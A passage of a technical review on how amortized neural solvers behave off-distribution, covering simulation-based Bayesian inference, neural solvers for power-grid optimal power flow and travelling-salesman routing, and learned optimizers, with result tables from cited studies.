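f(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ))

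A network that applies a function ρ to a sum over the observations gives the same output for every ordering of any dataset, including datasets unlike any in training. But if training used 10 to 30 observations and a new dataset has 3,000, the sum may be a hundred times larger than anything ρ received before. The design does not guarantee the right behaviour on larger datasets, which depends on training. *SelectPFN* (2026), which concerns networks that select the relevant variables in a regression, reaches a similar conclusion from theory. A small average loss does not guarantee accuracy on one particular true process. For the network to be reliable there, its accuracy "must therefore come from structure".

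Some networks also perform well without such a guarantee. Shreshtth and colleagues tested networks that estimate the 20 coefficients of a linear regression under ten kinds of noise, some skewed or with several peaks. A Set Transformer, which also ignores order but lets observations interact, had a squared error of 1.72 with mild Gaussian noise and 3.36 in the worst case. In that worst case, its 95 percent intervals still contained the true value 95.5 percent of the time. However, changing the noise changed the data very little, because the coefficients were so large that they contributed a variance of 1,620 to each output, while the Gaussian noise contributed at most 9.

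Broad enough training does leave little outside its distribution, as a second objection holds, but breadth has a drawback. In another experiment, Shreshtth and colleagues drew each task's coefficients from a fixed set of vectors and varied the size of the set. All the test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks.

| Possible coefficient vectors | Conventional method, error | Deep Sets, error | Deep Sets, coverage of 95% intervals | Set Transformer, error | Set Transformer, coverage of 95% intervals |
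|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.03 | 0.25 | 98.0% | 0.04 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 92.8% | 0.10 | 98.0% |
| 50 | 4.82 | 6.24 | 31.5% | 2.37 | 62.3% |

The conventional method, ridge regression, fits each dataset separately, so the size of the set hardly affects it. The error of Deep Sets went from a twentieth of ridge regression's to more than ridge regression's. Larger networks and more training tasks might recover the lost accuracy, but they add expense, and the designers must still foresee what to include.

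### Four kinds of shift

What a solver must do on an unfamiliar problem depends on what has changed. Consider estimating a quantity θ from n measurements. The prior for θ is a standard normal distribution, and each measurement adds noise of variance σ². If the measurements average x̄, the posterior has

mean = n x̄ / (n + σ²)

variance = σ² / (n + σ²)

Suppose a network learns this task with n between 10 and 20 and σ² between 0.5 and 2, and receives n and σ² along with the data.

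An unfamiliar instance is a dataset that these settings could produce but hardly ever do, such as one that averages 6. The correct rule is the same as in training, and the network has to extend it to new values.

A problem parameter may also lie beyond its trained range. If σ² is 50 and n is 10, the correct weight on x̄ is 0.17, whereas all the weights in training were between 0.83 and 0.98. To find the correct weight, the network must receive σ² as an input and must have learned how the weight depends on it from examples in which the weight barely varied. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), a guide to software for amortized inference, describes how to vary such settings during training and give them to the network as inputs. The same method handles a range of possible priors. It widens the trained range, but values beyond the new limits are still off-distribution.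 Perfect training would not remove this problem, because even the Bayes-optimal predictor for one set of regression tasks can fail on tasks outside that set.

Larger or longer problems require a rule that scales. With 1,000 measurements and σ² = 1, the correct variance is 0.001, while the smallest variance in training was 0.024. In routing or planning, a larger problem may also require more computation. A direct optimizer can run for longer, but a network with a fixed number of layers can't add computation.

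The last kind is a changed objective or constraint. If new knowledge rules out negative values of θ, then for ten measurements that average −0.55, with σ² = 1, the correct posterior mean moves from −0.5 to about 0.13. The data are the same as before, so no check on the input can detect the change, and a network that doesn't receive the constraint as an input gives its old answer, however well it generalizes. A direct or semi-amortized solver can use the new objective as soon as someone specifies it.

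### Learning posteriors from simulations

Amortized Bayesian inference is a good place to test the argument, because MCMC can often supply the answer that the network should have given. The most common method is neural posterior estimation. It needs a simulator, a program that generates artificial data x from parameters θ. Researchers draw θ from the prior, run the simulator, and repeat this many times. They then train a network q to give high probability to the θ that produced each x. The loss is the average of −log q(θ | x), which can be rewritten as

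average over simulated x of KL(p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x)) + constant

The loss is therefore smallest when the network outputs the exact posterior for every simulated dataset. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) states the matching result for networks that predict new observations instead of parameters. This training doesn't require computing the posterior or the likelihood p(x | θ), which has no usable formula for many simulators.

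The average is taken over simulated data, but users care about real data. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, explain that researchers have to use simulated data because they rarely have enough real data and do not have the exact posteriors. This does no harm as long as the simulator resembles reality. A mismatch between the two is called a simulation gap.

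A simulation gap causes two separate errors. The first, a wrong model, affects every method. The second affects only the network, which may drift away from the posterior that Bayes' rule implies for the assumed model. Kühmichel and colleagues contrast this with MCMC, which returns that posterior once it has converged, even if the model describes reality badly. The network's output may match no Bayesian update at all, and its intervals then have no clear meaning, even as statements about the wrong model.

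### What happens on unfamiliar data

Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, tested a case where the exact posterior is known. Their model has ten parameters with standard normal priors, and each is observed once with noise of variance 1. This is equivalent to ten copies of the VAE example with one latent number, so each parameter's posterior has mean x/2 and variance 1/2. They trained a network on 1,024 simulated pairs and then gave it observations in which all ten values were close to the same number. Once that number reached 2, the network's posterior variance fell to about zero, while the exact variance remained 1/2.

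The ten values were unusual in combination, though not individually, since simulated values have a standard deviation of 1.4. The average of ten simulated values has a standard deviation of 0.45, so it is 2 or more in about four of every million simulations and 3 or more in about one of every 100 billion. Unlimited simulation would cover these cases, because the model gives every dataset some probability, but no realistic number of simulations will. For the same reason, there is a limit to what broad training can achieve when problems have many dimensions.

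Schmitt and colleagues studied a simulation gap in a model of quick decisions, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. Five parameters describe the process under two conditions. Real participants sometimes guess early or let their minds wander, which the model ignores. Schmitt and colleagues simulated 100 datasets without such lapses, then made three contaminated versions in which lapses replaced 10 percent of the responses. For each dataset, they compared 4,000 samples from the network with 4,000 from converged MCMC, using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical.

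| Reaction times | Distance between the network's posterior and MCMC's (median) | Distance of the data summaries from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| No lapses | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Both | 1.90 | 2.33 |

Both methods used the same wrong model, so the first column measures only how far the network departs from that model. The two methods agreed closely when there were no lapses. This matters because learned posteriors can be overconfident even when the simulator is right, as *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) documents. Slow responses did much less damage than fast guesses, plausibly because the model already produces some slow responses.

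In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to infer 20 numbers describing handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4, using only half the normal spread of styles. Its error was 0.109 on images like those in training, 0.418 on more extreme styles and between 0.745 and 0.993 on the digits 5 to 9. Giving the network the digit's label as an extra input did not solve the problem. The error on extreme styles rose to 0.896, and the error on the new digits ranged from 0.693 to 1.223, because the label was little use for digits that never appeared in training.

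### Detecting a simulation gap

The last column of the reaction-time table comes from a detector that Schmitt and colleagues built into the network. The summary network compresses each dataset into a short list of numbers. An extra term in the training loss pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard normal distribution, which makes departures easy to measure. The user then flags real data whose summaries lie further from the simulated ones than a threshold set by a chosen false-alarm rate, as in the workflow of Li and colleagues. In the table, the ranking by summary distance matches the ranking by posterior error, so here the detector was a good guide to errors that users normally cannot see.

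Whether a network detects a shift in the data depends on what its summaries retain. In a test that estimated two means from 100 observations, a network with two summaries did not detect a change in the noise, and its estimates hardly suffered. Two numbers are enough to estimate two means and need not carry any information about the spread of the data. A network with four summaries detected the change but made larger errors in response to it.

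Detection also improves with the number of datasets. For a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, the test detected three wrong versions between 63 and nearly 100 percent of the time from a single time series, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. With five series it missed almost none. The real German data fell well below the threshold, which is reassuring, but the test has limited power with only one series.

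A gap between the simulator and reality can also leave the summaries looking normal. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) warn in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* that some model errors still produce data within the simulator's usual range. The summary network is also trained, so its output on strange data is an extrapolation too. Likelihood regret instead measures how much the answer can improve, so it doesn't rely on whether the input looks familiar, but it needs a new optimization for every input.

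### Repairing the network

One remedy is to simulate more training data near the real observation. *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (2024) recommends this to reduce "extrapolation bias", the error that arises when most training data look unlike the observation. But the network then specializes in one region, which loses much of the benefit of amortization. The method also fails if no parameter value makes the simulator produce data similar to the observation, a case the paper's accuracy guarantees exclude.

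Mishra and colleagues instead train on real data whose parameters nobody knows. Their method uses a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

p(x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(θ | x)

The left side doesn't contain θ, so the right side must be the same for every θ. If a network's approximation q(θ | x) replaces the exact posterior, the ratio generally varies with θ. The self-consistency loss is the variance of the log ratio over values of θ drawn from q. It is added to the usual loss on simulations.

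In the VAE example with one latent number, the exact posterior at x = 10 has mean 5 and variance 1/2, and the faulty encoder gave mean 1.5 with the same variance. The log ratio is then 7θ plus a constant, and its variance under q is 49 × 1/2 = 24.5. With the correct mean of 5, this variance would be zero. The loss therefore exposes the error without anyone supplying the right answer, because it is computed from the actual likelihood and prior, as in the objective-based training described earlier. After training, the network still answers in one pass.

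In the ten-parameter test, adding 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3 kept the network's posteriors almost exact, even for observations well beyond 3. Four were enough for a clear improvement. The networks trained with and without these observations had the same architecture and the same ideal solution, since the exact posterior minimizes both parts of the loss, but they behaved very differently far from the simulations, as expected from the third premise. The extra observations had to differ from the simulated ones, and did not help when they were centred on 0 like the training data.

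The results on real data were less even. Mishra and colleagues modelled yearly changes in air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States. For the parameter that links one year's change to the next, the standard network's posterior mean differed from the MCMC estimate by 0.153 on average, or three quarters of the prior's standard deviation. Training with data from 8 of the countries reduced the error to 0.031, and training with all 15 reduced it to 0.001. For the log noise level, the error fell only from 0.215 to 0.148 with 8 countries, then to 0.002 with all 15. The network trained on all 15 countries was tested on data it had already seen, so its results are weak evidence of how it would do on a new country.

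The method works best when the likelihood is known. If a second network has to learn the likelihood, the two networks can be consistent with each other and both be wrong. For example, a posterior that always equals the prior, whatever the data, is consistent with a likelihood that doesn't depend on θ. The loss also requires many evaluations of the density q, which makes it impractical for some of the most flexible networks, such as diffusion models. Finally, the method targets the posterior of the assumed model, so if that model is wrong, even a perfect correction gives the same misleading answer as MCMC.

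Error models address the faulty simulator itself by adding a step between simulation and observation that represents what the simulator leaves out. One such method, noisy neural posterior estimation, adds a fixed kind of random error to the simulated data during training. In *MA-SBI* (2026), it undid 97 percent of the damage on an epidemic model and 99 percent on a reaction-time model, where the errors were small and close to the assumed kind. It undid only 20 percent on one benchmark with a different error, and it increased the damage on another.

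O'Callaghan and colleagues learn the error model from real observations. They first train a network to imitate the simulator's likelihood. Then they fit a Gaussian error model and the posterior network together, so that simulations plus error match the real data. They compared methods on four tasks, using 100,000 simulations and, for the methods that need them, 10,000 "real" observations without known parameters. These observations came from altered simulators, so they could check the answers. The table gives the average difference between how often intervals contained the true value and how often they should have. Zero is ideal, negative values mean overconfidence, and intervals that never contained the true value would score about −0.5.

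| Task and what the simulator got wrong | Standard network | Self-consistency loss | Fixed error model | Learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells: dead cells missing from the core | −0.44 | −0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic: weekend cases reported on Mondays | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum: noisier measurements than assumed | −0.45 | −0.41 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stellar spectra: stars from an unusual population | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

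The self-consistency loss did badly here, but it had to use the learned likelihood. Its target was also the faulty model's posterior, so even minimizing it perfectly might not have produced good coverage. The learned error model came closest to ideal coverage overall, although its intervals on the pendulum task were clearly too wide. The standard network's point estimates were more accurate on that task (an error of 0.06 against 0.09), but its intervals were far too narrow.

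The weakness of the learned error model is that the researcher has to choose what form the error can take. Real observations without known parameters can show that simulations and reality differ, but not whether the parameters or the simulator should account for the difference, so the researcher's choice settles it. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, found that methods that train the network to give real and simulated data similar summaries have a related problem and can fail when the prior is wrong. The real parameters then differ from the simulated ones, and forcing the summaries to match can erase the difference that the network should report.

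## Fast predictive solvers for power grids and routing

Engineers can score any proposed solution to a power grid or delivery routing problem, because they can write down the objective and the constraints. This makes errors easier to judge than in simulation, where the right answer can be unclear. Both fields also have good conventional solvers to compare a network with. However, a prediction in these problems can be very close to the best solution and still be unusable.

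### Choosing generator outputs

Optimal power flow (OPF) means choosing how much power each generator produces so that a grid meets demand at the lowest cost. Grid operators solve it every 5 to 15 minutes (Suri, Hilmarsson and Bose, *WARP*, 2026). The input x lists the demand at each bus, which is a connection point in the grid. The output y lists the power from each generator and the voltage at each bus. Equality constraints require the power entering each bus to equal the power leaving it, and inequality constraints keep every generator, voltage and line within its limits. The full problem, AC-OPF, is non-convex and can have several local optima. Operators often use a linear approximation, DC-OPF, which assumes all voltages have the same magnitude and ignores line losses.

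Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts (MW). A distant plant charges $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line from it carries at most 100 MW. A plant in the town charges $50. The best choice is 100 MW from the distant plant and 50 from the local one, for $4,500 an hour. A network that predicts 102 and 48 is only slightly off, and its plan costs less, at $4,440 an hour, but it overloads the line. The best solution usually lies at some limit, as it does here, so even a small error can break that limit. If the network predicts the two outputs separately, they may also not add up to 150.

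### Completion and correction

Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021), in *DC3*, dealt with the two kinds of constraint separately. Their network predicts only some of the variables, written z. A completion step then solves the equality constraints for the rest, using Newton's method in the case of AC-OPF. A correction step reduces any remaining violation of the inequalities g ≤ 0 by moving down its slope:

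z ← z − γ ∇‖max(g, 0)‖²

where γ is the step size. Each correction also adjusts the completed variables so that the equalities continue to hold. Training passes its signal back through both steps, so the network learns to make predictions that they can repair.

In the example, suppose the network predicts 104 MW for the distant plant. Completion then sets the local plant to 46 MW. With γ = 0.25, each correction halves the overload, so five steps reduce it from 4 MW to 0.125 MW. If a fault lowers the line's limit to 80 MW and the network still predicts 104 MW, five steps leave an overload of 0.75 MW. A fixed number of corrections therefore has the same weakness as a fixed number of Newton steps. The corrections also don't lower the cost. If the network predicts 90 MW, the plan is within the limits, so the corrections leave it at $4,800 even though a cheaper plan exists.

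Donti and colleagues tested the method on a 57-bus grid with 100 held-out problems. Their conventional baseline was the solver in PYPOWER, a Python version of a widely used research package.

| Method | Cost | Largest equality violation | Largest inequality violation | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PYPOWER | 3.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.949 |
| Plain network | 3.69 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.001 |
| Network trained on solved examples, with completion | 3.81 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.039 |
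| DC3 | 3.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.089 |

The plain network's cost is below the optimum only because its plans do not balance supply and demand. On 97 of the 100 problems, DC3's cost was within 0.22 percent of PYPOWER's on average. On the other three, its cost was slightly too low because of constraint violations too small to show in the rounded table. The times cover the whole test set and assume a separate processor for each PYPOWER run, while DC3 used one graphics card. DC3 took 0.906 seconds on an ordinary processor. PYPOWER is a reasonable but undemanding baseline, and Donti and colleagues call their timings approximate.

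### Unfamiliar loads and grids

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, trained a range of solvers on a 118-bus grid and tested them without retraining under two shifts. The first roughly doubled the spread of the loads. The second used a standard heavy-load version of the grid with more congested lines and different operating limits, so it changed the constraints as well as the input. The table shows the AC-OPF results for an ordinary neural network and for a hybrid that checks a network's prediction and re-solves the problem if the prediction breaks a limit.

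| Solver | Test loads | Error in generator outputs | Worst line overload (average) | Cost gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | As in training | 0.31% | 0.5% | −0.01% | 11 ms |
| Network | More varied | 1.55% | 3.2% | −0.08% | 11 ms |
| Network | Heavy | 87.1% | 124% | −25.5% | 13 ms |
| Check and re-solve | As in training | 0.00% | 0.0% | 0.00% | 564 ms |
| Check and re-solve | Heavy | 0.00% | 0.0% | 0.00% | 600 ms |

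Under heavy load, the network's plans would push the most overloaded line to more than twice its rating. Penalizing broken limits during training did not prevent this, because the penalties used the old limits.

A conventional solver took 433 milliseconds on this grid, so the network was about 39 times as fast. On a 300-bus grid, the network was nearly 800 times as fast as the reference solver, but that solver was a weak baseline. It took 14.1 seconds, while the hybrid averaged 1.55 seconds even though it ran a complete AC-OPF solve on every test problem. The hybrid's solve failed on 11 percent of the problems. The network was about 86 times as fast as the hybrid.

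Giving the network a description of the grid can help. In *LUMINA*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2026) trained networks that take the grid's connections and line limits as inputs. They used grids with 30 and 57 buses for training and one with 118 for testing. A transformer trained by plain regression had a violation score of 26.3, while a network that distinguishes generators, loads and lines, trained with a penalty on violations, scored 0.9. However, the second network's solutions were further from the optimum, with an error of 2.8 against 2.0. Even when they trained a separate transformer for each grid, the violation score rose from about 0.06 at 30 buses to 15.4 at 500.

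Narrow training data may explain part of these failures. Researchers commonly generate loads by varying each one by up to 20 percent around its normal value. *PFΔ* (2025), a benchmark for the related problem of computing power flows, found that this gives too little variety.

*Loop-OPF* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) instead builds an optimization algorithm into the network. Each layer carries out one step of a standard method for DC-OPF, which raises a price on every overloaded line and then adjusts the generators in response. Training sets only two numbers per grid, which control the step sizes, and the layer receives the current grid as an input. If the iterations converge, the result is the cheapest feasible plan for that grid, whatever the two numbers are.

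Loop-OPF was tested on line and generator failures that never occurred in training, mixed with problems without failures. On a grid with 9,241 buses, its average worst overload was 0.35 percent and its cost gap was 0.02 percent. Two networks that also receive the changed grid as input but predict the plan directly had overloads of 2.5 and 17.6 percent and cost gaps of 0.17 and 32 percent. On a 1,354-bus grid, Loop-OPF still had an overload of 1.6 percent, because its guarantee holds at convergence and the test stopped after a limited number of steps.

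Chehade and Zhu did not time Loop-OPF against a conventional solver, so any speed advantage is unproven. Training roughly halved the number of steps it needed on congested grids. Each step takes 1.55 to 1.95 milliseconds on the three smaller grids, so 600 steps take about a second. Liu and colleagues solved a quadratic program with the constraints of a 300-bus grid in 11 milliseconds, though on different hardware.

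### Building a tour

In the travelling salesman problem, x is a list of city coordinates, y is an order in which to visit them, and the objective is the length of the round trip. A solver can easily ensure feasibility by ruling out cities it has already visited, so a bad prediction is always a valid tour that is too long.

*Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to produce a tour with a neural network and traces both to older hand-written rules. In the first, the network scores the unvisited cities given the tour so far, adds the city with the highest score, and repeats until none remain. In the second, the network scores every possible link between two cities in one pass, and a separate procedure assembles a tour from the high-scoring links. The network can learn from a conventional solver's tours or be rewarded directly for short ones.

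When a solver builds a tour one city at a time, a choice that looks best now can make the whole tour longer. Suppose four cities lie along a straight road at positions 0, 1, −2 and 5, and a salesman starting at 0 always goes to the nearest unvisited city. He visits 1, then −2, then 5, and returns to 0, travelling 16 units. The shortest tour is 14 units. From position 1, −2 was closer than 5, but going there first made the rest of the trip longer. A trained network can take the other cities into account and often avoids such mistakes, but under greedy construction it can't undo a choice either.

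### Larger and less regular maps

These solvers look good on maps with evenly scattered cities. Ba and colleagues report that BQ, a step-by-step solver, produced tours 0.35 percent longer than the reference tours for 100 cities and 2.3 percent longer for 1,000. They then tested published solvers, all trained on evenly scattered cities, on 228 benchmark maps with up to 100,000 points. These include real countries, circuit layouts and clustered cities. The gaps below show how much longer each solver's tours were than the best known tours, averaged over only the maps that solver completed.

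| Solver | Gap, under 1,000 cities | Gap, 1,000 to 10,000 | Gap, 10,000 to 100,000 | Average time, 1,000 to 10,000 | Maps solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 631 s | 228 |
| Random insertion | 10.6% | 15.3% | 16.4% | 0.05 s | 228 |
| BQ | 5.0% | 19.0% | 52.0% | 23 s | 164 |
| L2R | 5.9% | 9.2% | 8.5% | 16 s | 228 |
| DRHG, 1,000 rounds | 0.1% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 2,858 s | 228 |

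LKH-3, a conventional program that repeatedly improves a tour, is a very strong baseline. Random insertion is a weak baseline that adds cities in random order, putting each where it lengthens the tour least. Yet on maps with 1,000 to 10,000 cities, random insertion found better tours than BQ and was hundreds of times faster. Both map size and layout changed in this test, so it does not separate their effects. Layout clearly matters, since BQ's gap was 5 percent even on the small maps.

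L2R, another step-by-step solver, held up much better. It restricts the cities it considers at each step, and Ba and colleagues found that every neural solver that completed all the maps narrowed its choices in some way. This may help because a choice among a few nearby cities looks much the same on a large map as on a small one. DRHG repeatedly removes part of a tour and has a network rebuild it. It came closest to LKH-3, but was slower and less accurate than LKH-3 on the medium-sized maps. On the largest maps, it took about a fifth of LKH-3's time and produced tours 4.5 percent too long.

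Training a solver on the same kind of layout it will be tested on removes much of the error. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), the solver POMO had a gap of 7.0 percent on clustered cities, and a version trained on clusters had a gap of 2.6 percent. The cluster-trained version's tours also crossed themselves less often, 0.23 times on average instead of 1.19. The shortest tour on a flat map never needs to cross itself, so a user can recognize a crossing as an error without knowing the best tour.

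Larger networks help too. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) tested greedy solvers of several sizes on unevenly spread cities. On 1,000 cities, the smallest had a gap of 3.5 percent and the largest 1.4 percent. The largest took 16 minutes for the test set and LKH-3 took 10 hours, so a user could save hours by accepting slightly longer tours. But even the largest network's gap was almost seven times as large at 1,000 cities as at 100.

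### Finishing with a conventional solver

A hybrid can use a network for speed and a conventional solver for reliability. The simplest kind is a warm start, in which the solver begins from the network's prediction. With the solvers that dominate AC-OPF, a better guess does not always save steps, as it did with Newton's method for square roots.

These are interior-point methods, which approach the limits gradually from inside. They add a penalty to the cost that grows without bound near a limit, and then shrink it in stages. In the two-plant example, let s be the spare capacity on the line and μ the size of the penalty −μ log s. One more megawatt from the distant plant saves $30, so the best point at each stage satisfies

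30 = μ / s

The solver should keep 10 MW spare when μ = 300 and 0.1 MW when μ = 3. At the true optimum, s = 0, so a solver that starts there faces an infinite penalty. The solver also tracks a multiplier for each limit, which is the saving from relaxing that limit by one unit, here $30. A good start needs plant outputs, multipliers and a value of μ that are consistent with each other.

Suri and colleagues measured how the starting point affects IPOPT, a standard interior-point solver, on a 118-bus grid. From its default start, the solver needed 22.6 iterations on average. Starting from the exact solution alone, it needed 23.7. Adding the multipliers for the equality constraints cut this to 12.4, adding those for the variable limits cut it to 4.7, and adding the barrier parameter μ cut it to 3.3. Their network predicts all of these quantities and reduced the average to 5.4. Earlier papers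 had reported reductions of 30 to 46 percent from predicting the solution alone, but they compared against a worse starting point than the solver's default.

Reducing a solver's iterations does not reduce its running time proportionally. Taheri and Molzahn (2026), in *Not All Warm Starts Help*, restarted IPOPT from its own finished solutions on grids with up to 30,000 buses. With the complete solution and all multipliers, the median time saving was 47.6 percent, so even a perfect prediction made the solver only about twice as fast in their set-up. Of the 14 ways of supplying part of the solution with matching multipliers, 12 made the typical run slower. *Learning Interior Point Method Central Path Projection for Optimal Power Flow* (2025) instead lets the solver take a few steps, then uses a network to project from them where the solver's path is heading, which reduced each solve to four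 iterations.

A safeguard checks each learned step by measuring how far the new candidate is from solving the problem. The system keeps the step only if this error has fallen by a required amount, and otherwise takes a conventional step. In the square-root example at x = 100, the square of the guess 34 misses 100 by 1,056. A learned step to 40 would increase the miss to 1,500, so the safeguard would reject it and use the Newton step to 18.47. With a suitable acceptance rule, the hybrid keeps the conventional method's guarantee of convergence. Loop-OPF similarly allows only step sizes that meet a known condition for convergence. A routing system can keep a rebuilt stretch of a tour only if it is shorter, which guarantees that the tour never gets worse but not that it becomes the shortest.

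With a fallback, the conventional solver runs only when the prediction fails a check. If the network and the check take time t, the solver takes T, and a share p of the predictions fail, then

speed-up = T / (t + pT)

For the 118-bus grid, t is about 11 milliseconds and T is 433 milliseconds. If one prediction in ten fails, the hybrid is 8 times as fast as the solver. If all of them fail, as happened to Liu and colleagues, it is slightly slower. Every one of their test problems triggered the fallback, even under ordinary loads, so the hybrid's perfect accuracy came entirely from the solver. A shift in the data tends to raise p, which slows the system but leaves its answers sound.

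A hybrid's guarantees depend on which component produces the final answer. If a conventional solver meets its usual stopping tests, its answer satisfies the constraints and optimality conditions to within a small tolerance, however bad the prediction was. The optimum is global for DC-OPF but may be only local for AC-OPF. The solver may also fail to converge. All of Taheri and Molzahn's failed runs hit a limit of 300 iterations, so a practical system must be able to restart from the default point.

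A prediction that passes the check is guaranteed only to obey the limits. It may still be expensive, like the $4,800 plan for the town. The same is true of projection, which replaces an infeasible prediction with the nearest feasible plan. In Liu and colleagues' heavy-load test on DC-OPF, projection removed every violation in about 7 milliseconds, but the plans cost 3.8 percent more than necessary.

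### Good answers without search

Linear regression did surprisingly well in *ML-OPF-Bench*. On the 118-bus AC problem, its average error in generator outputs was 0.52 percent, compared with 0.31 percent for the neural network. Linear regression only multiplies the loads by fixed weights and adds them up, so it can't be comparing candidate plans.

The two-plant example shows how such a simple rule can succeed. If the town's demand is D, the best output for the distant plant is D when demand is at most 100 MW, and 100 MW when demand is higher. A network with a single ReLU unit can compute this as D − ReLU(D − 100), without evaluating the cost of any plan. In DC-OPF generally, the best outputs follow one linear rule while the same limits are binding, and a different linear rule when other limits bind. Liu and colleagues counted 3 combinations of binding limits in the training data for a 30-bus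 grid, 64 for 118 buses and 1,032 for 300. A network could learn to blend these rules and give excellent answers on familiar loads.

We know Loop-OPF runs an optimization algorithm because its designers built one in. On an uncongested grid with 2,869 buses and no failures, both Loop-OPF and an ordinary one-pass graph network had no line overloads and cost gaps below 0.001 percent, so nobody could tell from those scores which one was optimizing.

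Failure on unfamiliar problems also isn't enough to tell whether a network searches internally or applies fixed rules. Under heavy load, linear regression's error rose to 101 percent and the neural network's to 87 percent, which is consistent with both having learned fixed rules. But a network that searched internally using the old line limits would also have overloaded the lines.

In routing, some of the search may take place outside the network. GFACS uses a network's scores to guide a population of tours, which a conventional local search then shortens. On maps with fewer than 1,000 cities, Ba and colleagues measured a gap of 0.7 percent for the full system and 31.6 percent when the final round skipped the local search. A network that builds a good tour without outside help may score each next city by a learned rule, or it may compare possible continuations before choosing. Both methods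 could produce tours of the same length, so telling them apart requires evidence about the computation inside the network.

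## Learned optimizers on larger and longer tasks

A learned optimizer clearly involves optimization, because its designers put the network inside an optimization loop. At every step, the network receives the slope of the actual objective and outputs a change to the candidate solution. But the rule that turns slopes into changes is amortized, since the network learned it on earlier problems. Learned optimizers are therefore a good test of how much access to the objective helps a trained network off-distribution.

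The problem is to train another neural network, the model. A candidate solution is a full set of weights for the model, and the objective is the model's loss on its training data. The slope of the loss, or gradient, usually comes from a small random batch of that data, so it is a noisy estimate.

### From gradients to updates

Most people train models with hand-designed optimizers such as Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, and another of their squares. It moves the weight along the momentum, with smaller steps where gradients have been large. A learned optimizer passes similar statistics to a small network. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe a common design with 39 inputs for each weight. They include the weight's value, its gradient, its momentum over three time spans, averages of squared gradients for the weight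 and for its row and column, and eleven numbers that encode how many steps have passed. The network outputs a direction d and a magnitude m, and the weight θ changes by

θ ← θ − λ₁ d exp(λ₂ m)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are small constants, usually 0.001. The same network, with fewer than 200 adjustable numbers, handles each of the model's weights separately, so it can train a model of any size.

Meta-training sets those adjustable numbers, written φ. Each round picks a task, gives the model random starting weights and unrolls a training run of T steps with the current optimizer. A typical score is the average loss along the way:

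meta-loss = average over tasks of (1/T) Σₜ L(θₜ)

Some designers use the loss at the end of the run instead. They then adjust φ to lower the score and repeat.

In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a recurrent network as an optimizer that beat Adam on small problems. Longer runs are harder to train on because a tiny change in the optimizer's parameters, φ, alters every later step, so gradients passed back through the run can explode or vanish. In 2019, Luke Metz and others addressed this with evolution strategies, which try several slightly altered copies of φ and shift φ towards those that gave a lower loss. This needs no gradient through the run, but the simplest version must finish whole runs before each update. A later variant updates φ every 50 steps or so and lets the run continue.

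A learned optimizer can fail on new tasks even with exact gradients. Suppose a model has a single weight w and loss aw²/2, so its gradient is aw, and the optimizer learns one number η in the update w ← w − ηaw. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηa. If a lies between 1 and 4 in meta-training, η = 0.4 is a good choice, because it shrinks |w| by at least 40 percent per step on every task. For a = 10, however, the multiplier is −3, so w goes from 1 to −3, 9 and −27. For a = 0.01, w still has about two thirds of its starting value after 100 steps. The gradient gives the correct direction in both cases, but the learned step size is too large in the first and too small in the second.

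### The rules that networks learn

Real learned optimizers are more complicated than this, but researchers have found familiar mechanisms inside small ones. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained separate recurrent optimizers for linear regression, a two-variable test function with a curved valley, a toy classification problem and handwritten digits. Each optimizer received only gradients and kept a memory of earlier ones. Each had a lower average loss over a run than three hand-designed optimizers whose settings the researchers had picked from 2,500 random combinations.

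To see what the networks had learned, they held the memory fixed and plotted the update against the gradient. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate, or step size. The learned curves flattened for large gradients, which limits the damage from any one of them. Practitioners call this clipping. The memory also shifted the curve up or down, as momentum does. Near the state where the memory settles once gradients vanish, its main component follows

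v ← βv + αg + constant

where g is the gradient. This is the standard momentum rule, and for some optimizers the learned β exactly matched the best hand-tuned value.

Large gradients also pushed the memory into states with a flatter curve, which lowered the learning rate, much as Adam does through a different mechanism. In the regression and digit optimizers, the memory drifted from its starting state even without any gradient input, and this changed the learning rate over time. The drift acts as a built-in schedule, presumably suited to runs of about the length used in meta-training.

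The same mechanisms appeared across tasks, but their settings differed. Gradients in the regression optimizer were rarely large enough for clipping, while the optimizer for the curved valley relied on clipping more. A network can learn a recognizable optimization algorithm with settings, such as η = 0.4 above, that suit only its training tasks.

### VeLO

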